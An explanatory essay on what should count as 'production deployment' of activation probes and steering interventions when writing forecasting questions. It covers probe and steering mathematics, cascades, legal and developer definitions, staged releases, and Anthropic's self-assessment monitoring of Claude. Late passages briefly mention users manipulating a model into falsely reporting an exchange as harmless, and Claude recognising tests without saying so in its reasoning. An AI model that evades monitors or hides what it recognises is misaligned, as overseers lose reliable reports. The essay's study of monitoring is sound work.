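# What counts as a production deployment of an activation probe or steering intervention

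## How probes and steering work inside a model that serves users

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while handling a request. It returns a score, such as the likelihood that the request seeks help with a cyberattack. A steering intervention changes the same kind of numbers to alter what the model writes. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published work on probes for their commercial models, Claude and Gemini. People who forecast AI progress now ask whether such tools have reached "production deployment".

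Suppose a company runs a probe for a month on every message customers send to its chatbot and stores the scores without using them. One forecaster counts this as deployment because the probe ran on real customers' messages. Another does not, because the probe didn't change any of the chatbot's answers. Both have the facts right but define "deployment" differently, so nothing more the company could disclose would settle their disagreement.

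### Forecasting questions and resolvers

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, worded so that people can give a probability and someone can later determine the answer. Its resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine the answer, and its resolver is the person or body that applies them. On Metaculus, a platform that scores its members' forecasts, only administrators resolve questions, though the platform may assign the most important ones to a named individual or group.

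Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reasonably interpret the criteria differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. The pooled forecast is also worse, because it averages answers to two different questions. Metaculus labels a failed question "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is unclear. The chatbot example belongs under "Annulled".

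Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test, credited by the platform to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, that a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. A clairvoyant who watched every server at the company would see the probe running and producing scores, but would still need to know what the question's author meant by "deployed".

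Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sells" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the bet. Good wording can settle such questions in advance. The prediction market Kalshi has a standard contract on whether an AI company will release a given model, and its *MODELRELEASE* rules count a release to only some paying members but not a closed beta. Forecasters therefore know what counts, even if they would have chosen a different rule. Writing a similar rule for probes and steering requires some knowledge of what these tools do during a request.

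### The path of a request

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in current models. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer revises it based on earlier tokens. An activation is the vector for a given token at a given layer. Papers also call it a "hidden state", and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses "residual stream" for the representation that passes from one layer to the next.

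A served model answers requests through a product or an API, which lets customers' own software send it text. A single request goes roughly as follows, with layer numbers given only as examples.

1. The server splits the message into tokens and batches them with tokens from other customers' requests.
2. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, known as prefill. Every layer computes an activation for every token.
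3. A probe at layer 12 takes the activations there and computes a score. The pass continues as it would have without the probe.
4. A steering intervention at layer 15 adds a vector to the activations there. Every layer above works from the altered numbers.
5. The top of the stack yields a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one.
6. That token goes back in at the bottom, and the model runs again to produce the one after it. This phase, known as decoding, repeats until the response is complete. The probe can take a fresh reading on each pass, and steering can add its vector again.

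*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between steps 3 and 4. The software extends vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving models, to give access to a model's internal states. "Passive programming" captures the states without affecting generation, while "active programming" alters them to change the output. One demonstration computes a score before the model produces its first output token, so an operator could use that score to refuse a request before the user saw any output.

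*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a serving system that batches requests but switches probes and steering on or off for each one separately. A tool can therefore be on a production server and do nothing for most of the traffic. Blum and colleagues call such tools "deployed but inactive", which is normal engineering usage, but a forecaster who takes "deployed" to mean "in use" could misread it.

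### The linear probe

The simplest probe is linear. Write x for the activation. The probe has one weight for each entry of x, collected in a vector w, and a single offset b:

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product w·x multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the probe flags any activation that scores above it.

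In a model whose activations have only two entries, a probe might have w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For an activation x = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. For x = (0.3, 0.8), the sum is 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.7, and σ(−0.7) is about 0.33. With τ = 0.8, the probe flags only the first activation, and with τ = 0.9, it flags neither.

Developers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used activations from a layer near the middle of the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) got its best results by joining the activations from all layers into one long vector.

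A request has many tokens, so the system must combine many probe readings into one decision. The linear probe in Kramár and colleagues' comparison averages w·x over the whole prompt before applying the sigmoid. This works badly on very long prompts, where a short harmful passage barely changes the average. Cunningham and colleagues score the exchange continuously, so the operator can stop a response partway through. They keep a running average that favours recent tokens, and a single spike counts for less than sustained high readings. For example, if each update gives equal weight to the old average and the new reading, a single reading of 4 among zeros raises the average to 2, and the next zero lowers it to 1. Two readings of 4 in a row raise it to 3.

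Lowering the threshold τ catches more attacks but also flags more innocent requests. The choice of threshold may not matter much in research. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), for example, uses a probe to predict whether a model will call a tool, and counts 0.5 or more as a yes. The choice matters a great deal on user traffic, because attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are attacks, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests produces about 10,000 false alarms, or a hundred for every attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose their thresholds using a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

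The probe's formula outputs a yes or a no. Other software determines whether to log that answer, alert a reviewer or stop the response, so two companies could run identical probes with quite different effects.

### Why a probe costs little to run

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of serving if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe avoids most of that cost because the served model has already computed the activations to answer the user, so the only added computation is the multiplication and the sum.

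Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested a linear probe with 5,377 parameters against language-model monitors. It put two of those monitors at around 8 billion parameters each, a guess from press reports because the developers had not published the figures.

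The saving depends on running the probe during the original pass. To score last month's stored conversations, a company must put the text through the model again unless it also kept the activations. Probes need little arithmetic, but they can still be hard to add to a serving engine, because the optimisations that make the engine fast also make its internal states hard to reach. Blum and colleagues found two popular research tools, TransformerLens and NNsight, too slow for production use. A probe's success in a laboratory notebook is therefore weak evidence that a company could immediately switch it on for its customers.

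### Cascades

A cascade is a chain of classifiers in which one that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. A probe suits the first stage well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) pairs a probe with a prompted or fine-tuned language model as the second stage.

Kramár and colleagues give a general form with two thresholds. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes. If it is at or above the upper one, the system flags the request immediately. If it is between the two, a language model classifies the request. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, both activations in the example above (0.33 and 0.88) would go to the language model. If 8% of requests fall in the middle band, the system runs the language model on 8% of traffic and the probe, which takes little compute, on all of it.

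A simpler design has one threshold and escalates everything above it to a better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues explain why the first stage can then be fairly crude. If a flag led to refusal, every false alarm would turn away a legitimate user, so the threshold would have to be high. Here a flag only triggers a second look, so a false alarm uses only some extra computation, and the operator can set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all attacks. However, an attack that scores below the threshold never reaches the better classifier.

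In the one-threshold design, a probe can run on every request without ever causing a refusal by itself. It determines which conversations get closer scrutiny, and a forecaster has to decide whether that counts as affecting the user.

### Steering

Write h for the activation at the layer where the intervention takes place. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a steering vector, a fixed direction in the space of activations, and α is a number that sets how far to push. A common way to obtain v is to run two contrasting sets of examples through the model and subtract one average activation from the other. Suppose that polite replies average (2, 1.5) and rude ones (0.5, −0.5). The difference is (1.5, 2), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). If the current activation is h = (1, −0.5), then α = 2 moves it to (2.2, 1.1), towards politeness. With α = −2 it moves to (−0.2,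 −2.1), the other way.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this method on a full-size model. It adds the vector at layer 40 for every token, which leaves half the network to process the change. The control is a run with α = 0, where nothing is added and the model should behave as usual.

The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. Like probing, steering saves computation because it needs no additional pass through the model, according to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026). Steering is harder to get right, because a badly chosen α produces bad text, whereas a badly chosen probe threshold produces wrong flags. The same paper warns that steering too strongly reduces fluency. There is no standard scale for steering strength. *Therefore I am. I Think* used strengths of 4, 8 and 12 in most of its experiments but needed 10, 20 and 30 for one combination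 of model and benchmark. Public chatbots receive varied inputs, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength often gave poor results across such inputs.

One remedy is to steer only when the model's activations meet a condition. Blum and colleagues implement an example that compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored "condition" vector and, if the two are similar enough, adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. The system has to read from a lower layer than the ones it changes, because a pass runs through the layers in order. Such a tool checks every request for which the operator has switched it on, but it alters responses only to those that meet the condition, which may be few.

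## What "deployment" means in law, software engineering and developers' policies

A steering tool that checks every request but changes few of them can count as deployed under one definition and not under another. Legislators and AI companies have already written several definitions, so a question writer need not invent one. Most of these definitions concern the release of a model, though, and a probe is only one part of the system around it.

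### The legal definitions

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or build into other software, for example by selling access through an API (section 22757.11(e), in AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53*, 2025). Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so lending a new model to an outside laboratory for safety testing is not deployment.

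Use by the company's own staff is not deployment under this law either. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they review safeguards before deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The "or" implies that these are different acts. By default, a large developer must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

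New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition word for word, including the exclusion for development and evaluation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's listing. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York doing academic research on AI. The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a model can apparently operate there without being deployed. Because two states share the definition, it is the obvious one to use for a question about American companies.

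The EU's AI Act uses different words. Its definitions are in European Commission's *Article 3*, and three of them bear on release:

- "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays.
- "Placing on the market" means doing that for the first time.
- "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union", for the purpose the provider intended.

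The Act also uses the word "deployer", which in EU law means the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a bank that runs a chatbot it bought from another company. In California, the company that deploys a model is the one that makes it available. A question about "the deployer" that doesn't name a jurisdiction could therefore refer to either company.

The phrase "for own use" may bring internal deployment within the Act, though Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Pistillo argues that a provider can put a system into service by making it available to its own staff in the EU, unless the system exists solely for scientific research. OpenAI's staff, Pistillo notes, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Use by staff in the EU during such a period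 could count as deployment on this reading of the Act, but would not on California's wording.

Article 2 of the Act, in the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems that exist only for scientific research and development, as well as testing before a product reaches the market or goes into service. The second exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3 defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. If the provider meets certain conditions, such testing doesn't count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. A trial on real people can therefore fall under the Act without being a release. Of the legal categories here, this is the closest to a company trying out a probe on its customers.

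Article 3 defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or an AI system that fulfils a safety function for that product or system, which arguably includes a probe that screens for misuse. But the definitions of market release cover systems and general-purpose models, and don't separately define when a safety component inside a released system goes into service.

### Internal and external deployment in developers' frameworks

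Developers use "deploy" more broadly than California does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, refers to both "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" models, so a question about "any deployed Claude model" would, in Anthropic's usage, include models that customers can't use. The policy commits Anthropic to regular Risk Reports on every public model. The reports cover an internal model only if it could pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports, either because it might act against its developers' intentions in high-stakes settings or because it might automate research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

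OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and EU requirements, uses the word in both senses. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed "externally, and in some cases internally". It later says that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and "internal use", and may deploy it, which implies that internal use is not deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its main safety policy, defined deployment more narrowly, as the range of ways of releasing a technology "for external impact".

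The later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High" capability. Models that reach "Critical" capability also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. According to a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, external deployment calls for protection against misuse by customers, while large-scale internal deployment of a model with high cyber capabilities probably calls for protection against the model's own misbehaviour. If so, a probe on internal traffic may have quite a different purpose from one on customers' requests, even if both read the same activations.

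Pistillo quotes a Google DeepMind threshold that a model would meet if it could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI. This threshold measures a capability, which a model could have before anyone outside the company had used it, so a question writer can't use it to distinguish internal from external deployment.

Companies also revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A question that uses a company's wording should name the version, or its meaning may change before the question closes.

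### A released model can carry a safeguard on trial

All of these texts concern whether a model or a system has reached its users. Suppose a company releases a model in March and in June starts a trial of a probe that scores every message and stores the scores. Under every definition above, the model has been deployed since March. In June, it is true that "the probe runs on a deployed model", but this could easily be shortened to "the company has deployed the probe", which is a stronger claim.

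Conversely, a probe that stops responses from an unreleased model used by a thousand employees is fully operational, even though California law would not consider that model deployed.

A company can also add, retrain or remove a probe without releasing a new model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and it must describe in its framework how it judges whether a modification is substantial. A linear probe does not change the model's parameters, so a developer could reasonably decide that adding one requires no new report. Even when a report is due, the developer must include information such as the release date, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments, but does not have to identify the kind of classifier that screens the traffic.

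The companies' frameworks describe safeguards only in general terms. Anthropic lists "classifier guards" among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI lists classifiers among its post-launch monitoring tools. Either term could describe a probe or a second language model that reads the conversation as text, so neither term is enough to show that a probe has been deployed.

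### How engineers release a tool in stages

Software engineers have better terms for this because they often release one component at a time. Companies use these terms loosely, so this section gives their common meanings. "Deployed" can describe a tool that is switched off, as in Blum and colleagues' system, but the names of the release stages are more precise.

In the earlier example, a probe wrongly flags 1% of the innocent requests among a million. Here, the million requests are one day's traffic, and the company refuses every flagged request once it starts acting on the flags.

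| Stage | Requests the probe runs on | What happens to a flag | Wrong refusals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | Test messages sent to a copy of the service | Engineers inspect it | None |
| Offline replay | Stored requests that the service has already answered | It goes into an analysis | None |
| Shadow deployment | All live requests | It goes into a log | None |
| Canary release | 1% of live requests | The service refuses the request | About 100 |
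| A/B test | Half of live requests | The service refuses the request | About 5,000 |
| Full release | All live requests | The service refuses the request | About 10,000 |

An error in staging wastes some of the engineers' time, while an error in offline replay distorts the company's estimate of how well the probe works. If the company picks a bad threshold based on that estimate, users may suffer later.

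Shadow deployment is the first stage at which a fault can reach a customer. A wrong flag from the probe harms no one, because nobody acts on it. But the probe runs alongside the model as it answers, so a bug that slows or crashes the server can delay or lose real responses. Shadowing a steering intervention takes more compute than shadowing a probe, because the server must generate a second, steered response that the user never sees.

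In a canary release, engineers give a small share of users the new behaviour and raise the share if they find no problems. An A/B test randomly assigns users to two groups so that the company can compare them, for instance on how often they complain. The two can look the same from outside on a single day, but they differ in purpose. A canary release normally ends in a full release or a withdrawal, while an A/B test may show that the probe isn't worth having.

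The table covers only false alarms, and the effects of a missed attack are different. During shadow deployment, any safeguard the company already had stays in place, so an attack the probe misses is no more likely to succeed than before. After a full release, the company may have retired that safeguard to save computation. An attack the probe misses may then succeed, and it may harm people who have never used the service.

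Most people would agree that a full release is production deployment and that staging and offline replay are not. They are most likely to disagree about shadow deployment, covered in the section on the Claude probes, and about small or short canary releases.

### The four tests

A definition for probes and steering has to cover the tool, the requests it runs on, what its output does, and how anyone outside the company could know about the deployment. A case has to pass a test on each of the four.

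1. **Mechanism.** The tool takes a model's activations as input, or changes them while the model runs. A classifier that reads only text fails, however good it is.
2. **Traffic.** The tool runs on user traffic to a served model, meaning requests that people or organisations outside the developer send for their own purposes and not to test the system. The question sets a minimum share of requests and a minimum period.
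3. **Effect.** The tool's output changes something beyond its own records. It may change the response, or it may lead to a human review or action against an account. Scores that nobody acts on fail.
4. **Evidence.** By the question's deadline, a public source from an identifiable person or organisation shows that the tool passes the other three.

The definitions of deployment in the statutes and company frameworks above don't depend on how a safeguard works, so none of them supplies the mechanism test. A resolver can't assume that the "advanced classifiers" in an announcement are probes, even though most readers of a question about probes will take the mechanism for granted.

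The first half of the traffic test closely follows California's statute in requiring a third party and excluding access for evaluation. It also excludes staff use, so a question writer who cares about internal deployment must ask about it separately, for reasons covered in the discussion of whose requests count. The statute has no equivalent of the test's minimum share and period. Under the statute, making a model available to one third party is enough, which may be reasonable for models because someone outside the company then has access. A safeguard is different because a company can try it on a small share of its traffic over a weekend and then drop it.

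The effect test loosely resembles the EU's phrase "for its intended purpose", since a probe built to prevent misuse doesn't serve that purpose while the company merely stores its scores. But the phrase itself would make a poor test, because the company could say that the purpose of the trial was to collect scores. Asking what the output changed avoids an argument about intentions. A question writer may still want to count only tools that block responses and exclude passive monitoring, where a flag leads to a later review.

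The evidence test is needed because the person resolving the question, unlike Tetlock's clairvoyant, has to rely on evidence. Public documents from large developers carry some legal weight. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for some statements made in good faith, so a false claim about a probe is risky for a large developer. In New York the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both laws also let developers redact their required documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and the details of a misuse detector are an obvious candidate for redaction. A large developer may therefore be able to use a probe without lawfully having to disclose it.

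### One company, four ways to get a different answer

Larkfield is an invented company that sells a chatbot. A forecasting question asks whether it will have an activation probe in production deployment by 30 November. To pass the question's traffic test, the probe must cover at least 10% of customers' requests for at least 30 days. The table shows each step Larkfield takes over the year and the tests that step passes by the end of the month in which it starts. For the October step, it shows the tests passed as of 30 November.

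| Start | What Larkfield does | Mechanism | Traffic | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A second language model reads all customers' messages as text and refuses some. A blog post describes it. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 April | A probe stops some responses to Larkfield's 400 employees. A blog post describes it. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 July | The probe scores all customers' messages and stores the scores. A blog post says that nobody acts on them. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
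| 1 October | The probe begins to refuse customers' requests. Larkfield tells no one. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the evidence column, "yes" means the public can see what Larkfield is doing, whether or not that satisfies the other tests. On 15 December the company publishes a report describing the October change. The report is two weeks too late, so the question resolves No when all four tests are applied.

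Without the mechanism test, the January classifier would be enough to resolve the question as Yes, even though it never read or modified an activation. A forecaster who had studied probes closely and seen no sign of one at Larkfield would then score worse than someone who knew only that the company screened its traffic.

Without the traffic test, the April probe would count, even though it stops responses only for Larkfield's employees. The share of customers affected and the length of time also matter. If Larkfield had announced in April that the probe would refuse requests from 1% of its customers for two days, a question that required only "customers' requests" would have resolved Yes.

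If the question does not include an effect test, the July probe counts because it reads activations on every customer's message for months, even though no customer gets a different answer because of it. The two forecasters at the start disagreed about this. Without that test, the first forecaster is right.

Without the evidence test, the correct answer on 30 November is Yes, because the probe has been triggering refusals for two months. The resolver can't know this. According to the latest public statement, the July post, nobody acts on the scores, so a careful resolver would probably answer No and learn of the mistake two weeks later.

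## Deciding whether the tool reads or changes activations

Larkfield's January classifier was easy to categorize because it read only text, but some real safeguards are harder. They may reuse part of the served model, combine a probe with other classifiers, or alter activations only during training. In October 2026 Anthropic described a safeguard that reuses what Claude has already computed about a conversation but has Claude write the verdict as text.

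### Clear cases

A linear probe on the served model's activations passes the mechanism test, and so does a steering vector that the server adds to them while the model answers. The probe doesn't have to be linear. Kramár and colleagues define a probe as "a small model trained on the internal hidden states" of the model the developer wants to monitor. They also tested probes that pass activations through a small neural network, and probes that learn how much weight to give each token.

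The prompted language model used as a comparison for the probes reads only text, so it clearly fails this test. Developers call both kinds of tool "classifiers". Anthropic's post *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) uses the word for versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned to detect harmful use, while *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses the term "linear probe classifiers".

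The activations the tool reads have to come from the served model. If Larkfield runs a small open model over every message and trains a linear probe on that model's activations, the result is a probe, and building it takes much the same skills, but it fails this test. Nearly every neural text classifier ends by multiplying its own final activations by a set of weights and turning the total into a score. If any model's activations were enough, Larkfield's January classifier would pass too, and the test would exclude almost nothing.

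### Classifiers that reuse the served model's layers

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for cheaper ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the larger model. The researchers tried to save most of this by reusing computation the larger model had already done, either with a linear probe or by retraining only the model's last layer or last few layers.

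In the version with one retrained layer, a request passes through the lower layers as usual, and two copies of the last layer then process the result. The original produces the reply to the user. The retrained copy completes a fixed piece of text, added after the request, with either "harmful" or "not". The team trained this copy on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about bioweapons. It detected harmful test prompts about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% of the large model's computation. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement. These tests used stored prompts, and nobody had yet tried to attack the new classifiers directly.

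A retrained layer seems to pass the mechanism test, because it takes activations from the served model as input and can't run without them. It arguably also fits Kramár and colleagues' definition, since it is a trained model much smaller than the one it monitors.

Cunningham and colleagues, however, list partly retrained models separately from probes. A retrained layer is a working part of a language model that predicts the next word, and if one retrained layer counts as a probe, there is no obvious number of layers at which to stop. The team retrained up to half of the layers, and a company that retrained all of them would have an ordinary second model that reads text. Size is also a poor guide. The team could not publish its true computation figures, but in its illustrative ones, one retrained layer needs 4.25% of the served model's computation, while a small standalone text classifier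 needs only 2%.

The better dividing line is where the classifier gets its input. It passes if it branches off from activations that the served model has computed, and fails if the company loads the retrained model on another server and sends it the text. The same classifier can pass or fail depending on how engineers connect it, because the test is about what the tool takes in. Only the first arrangement saves computation, which is what makes these methods attractive. Many readers wouldn't call a retrained layer a "probe", so a question that uses the word should specify whether such a classifier counts.

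### Classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one token. The numbers are called features. Researchers use them because a single feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as pathogens or stolen passwords. For an activation h, the features are

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

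where E is a matrix and c a vector, both learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A classifier can then compute a score from the features, σ(u·f + d), with its own weights u and offset d.

One could object that this classifier reads features and only the autoencoder reads activations. The autoencoder is also large. If h has 5,000 entries and the autoencoder has 65,000 features, computing the features takes 325 million multiplications per token, while a linear probe on h takes 5,000.

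Combining the two formulas answers the first objection, because the resulting score, σ(u·ReLU(Eh + c) + d), depends only on h. It has the same form as the small neural-network probes that Kramár and colleagues tested, except that its first layer was trained for a different purpose. The 325 million multiplications are still far fewer than the 8 billion operations per token that a small text classifier needed in the comparison described earlier. A classifier on the served model's sparse-autoencoder features therefore passes.

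A company can also use a sparse autoencoder without running it on any live request. Its staff might study features in old conversations, learn what a certain kind of fraud looks like, and train a text classifier to catch it. Because that classifier takes in only text, it doesn't count as a production deployment of an activation probe or steering intervention, even if a blog post truthfully credits interpretability research for it.

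### Tools with several components

Probes often work alongside other classifiers. In the two-threshold cascade described earlier, a language model classifies only the requests that the probe leaves undecided. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines linear probes with external classifiers.

A strict resolver could decide that a cascade doesn't count as a probe if a language model makes the final decision on suspicious requests, but this would exclude systems in which a probe decides most requests by itself. If the resolver instead counted any system that contains a probe, a company could add one with almost no influence to an ordinary text classifier and claim to have deployed a probe.

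A workable rule is that a tool with several components passes this test if at least one component takes the served model's activations as input or changes them, and removing that component would change the tool's decisions on some requests.

Suppose Larkfield averages a probe's score with a text classifier's score and refuses any request that averages 0.6 or more. One request scores 0.9 on the probe and 0.4 on the text classifier. With equal weights, the average is 0.65, so Larkfield refuses the request. The text classifier alone would have allowed it, so the probe changed the decision. If the probe had only 1% of the weight, the average would be 0.405 and Larkfield would answer. A probe with so little weight could change a decision only when the text classifier's score was already within about 0.01 of the threshold. Strictly, such a tool still passes the rule, so a question writer who worries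 about nominal probes should set a minimum share of decisions that the probe has to affect.

Outsiders can seldom check directly whether a probe contributes to decisions, so a developer's plain statement that it does should normally be enough. The section on the Claude probes covers how much weight the probe has in Claude's cascade.

The other three tests then apply to the component that reads or changes activations. If a text classifier screens every request and passes 2% of them to a probe, the safeguard covers all traffic but the probe covers only 2%, which is too little for a question that requires 10%. If the probe screens first instead, it runs on every request.

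### Steering that ends before release

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors included steering applied only during training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. The researchers fine-tuned models on data likely to teach an unwanted trait while adding the vector for that trait. If the added vector already produces the flattery, fitting the data requires less change toward flattery in the model's parameters. The researchers then removed the vector, and the finished model showed less of the trait than it would have with ordinary fine-tuning.

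Steering used only during training does not count as a production deployment, because the server adds nothing to the activations when it serves the model. In the notation used earlier, α is 0 and h′ is the same as h, so there is nothing to switch off and no share of traffic to measure. Training-time steering does change the finished model's activations, and users get different answers because of it. A company could truthfully say that it had used steering to make its product. But all fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a test that counted training-time steering because of its effects would have to count every other kind of training too. Whether a company used activation steering while training a model that it later released is a separate question.

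Announcements can group steering with other methods. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic on safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5 that work through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Only steering vectors change activations directly, and the "or" makes it unclear which of the three Anthropic used.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Self-assessment is harder to judge because it does well on the other tests, so whether it counts as a probe depends almost entirely on its mechanism. According to Business Today, Anthropic says self-assessment has run on a large portion of Claude's global traffic since June 2026 and is available on every Claude model released since Fable 5. Its flags lead to further investigation, but it does not block anything itself, so it is a form of passive monitoring.

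The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* that after Claude answers, it receives a hidden instruction to review the whole conversation, including its own answer. Claude then writes a short assessment that the user never sees. Business Today adds that the assessment can include the reason for a flag, the category of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused the request.

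Prothom Alo reports that the check adds ten tokens and less than 2% more computation, because Claude doesn't have to process the conversation again. Ten tokens is only a few words, so most checks presumably produce little more than a label. The saving probably comes from key-value caching, a standard technique that a Japanese trade article, @IT's *AIへの「念のためプロンプト」はもう逆効果 Claudeのトークンを浪費する6つのアンチパターン*, explains in its advice to Claude's business customers. The server can store the working state that the model builds during prefill and reuse it whenever new text begins with exactly the same words. The hidden instruction comes after the conversation, so everything before it is unchanged.

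According to Anthropic's own figures, as reported by Business Today, self-assessment on Fable 5 catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Prothom Alo gives 78% as the share of all harmful conversations, which is a stronger claim. Business Today's figure excludes any attack the more expensive classifier misses, so the true detection rate could be lower.

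There is a reasonable argument that this is a probe in all but name. The cache holds vectors that the model has computed from its activations at each layer, and the verdict depends on them. The mathematics is similar too. When a model chooses its next token, it multiplies its final activation x by a separate set of weights for each candidate. If the only candidates are "harmful" and "not", the probability of the first is

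P("harmful") = σ((w₁ − w₂)·x)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the two words. This is the formula of a linear probe with no offset.

Claude's self-assessment depends on its cached state and a final activation, but so does every word a language model writes, including an answer about the weather. If that dependence were enough to count as probing, every chatbot reply would be the output of a probe. A probe is usually defined as a separate classifier trained on a model's activations, and self-assessment has no such classifier. Claude uses its ordinary layers to read its cache and write a verdict, and the rest of Anthropic's system works from that text.

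Four tools that append a question about harm to the user's text illustrate the difference between reading and changing activations. The first three come from the 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Tool | What produces the verdict | Form of the verdict | Mechanism test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix probe | A linear probe on the activation at the end of the added question | A score | Passes |
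| Retrained last layer | A retrained copy of the model's last layer | The probability of "harmful" | Passes |
| Prompted model | The model's own layers | The probability of "harmful" | Fails |
| Self-assessment | The model's own layers | Text | Fails |

A tool's output format doesn't determine whether it reads activations. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's tools for turning an activation into a plain English description. Their output is text, but they read activations because a separate component takes activations as input.

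The distinction matters because a probe could pick up something that the model doesn't put into words. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests, those autoencoders found signs that Claude had recognised a test when its written reasoning never mentioned one. A self-assessment contains only what Claude writes, so a user who talks Claude into helping with an attack might also talk it into reporting that the exchange was harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity, particularly when users try to get around its safeguards. However, Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that probes might withstand direct attacks less well than separate classifiers, partly because probes are built into the model being attacked.

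Self-assessment may still be the more useful tool for some purposes. Prothom Alo reports that Claude caught 90% of certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks that Anthropic had left out of the training data. It also reports that in August the system found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, linked to a single customer, which Anthropic passed on to law enforcement. A forecaster asking whether Claude's traffic is monitored effectively should probably count self-assessment, but one asking whether tools that read activations are used outside research should not.

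### What "internal monitoring" can mean

A news report could accurately call self-assessment "internal monitoring", and a reader who knows about probes could easily think this means Anthropic reads Claude's activations. "Internal" may refer to the inside of the model, to records the company keeps from users, or to the company's own staff and their use of the model. When Prothom Alo calls Claude's verdict a short "internal" assessment, the word means that users don't see it.

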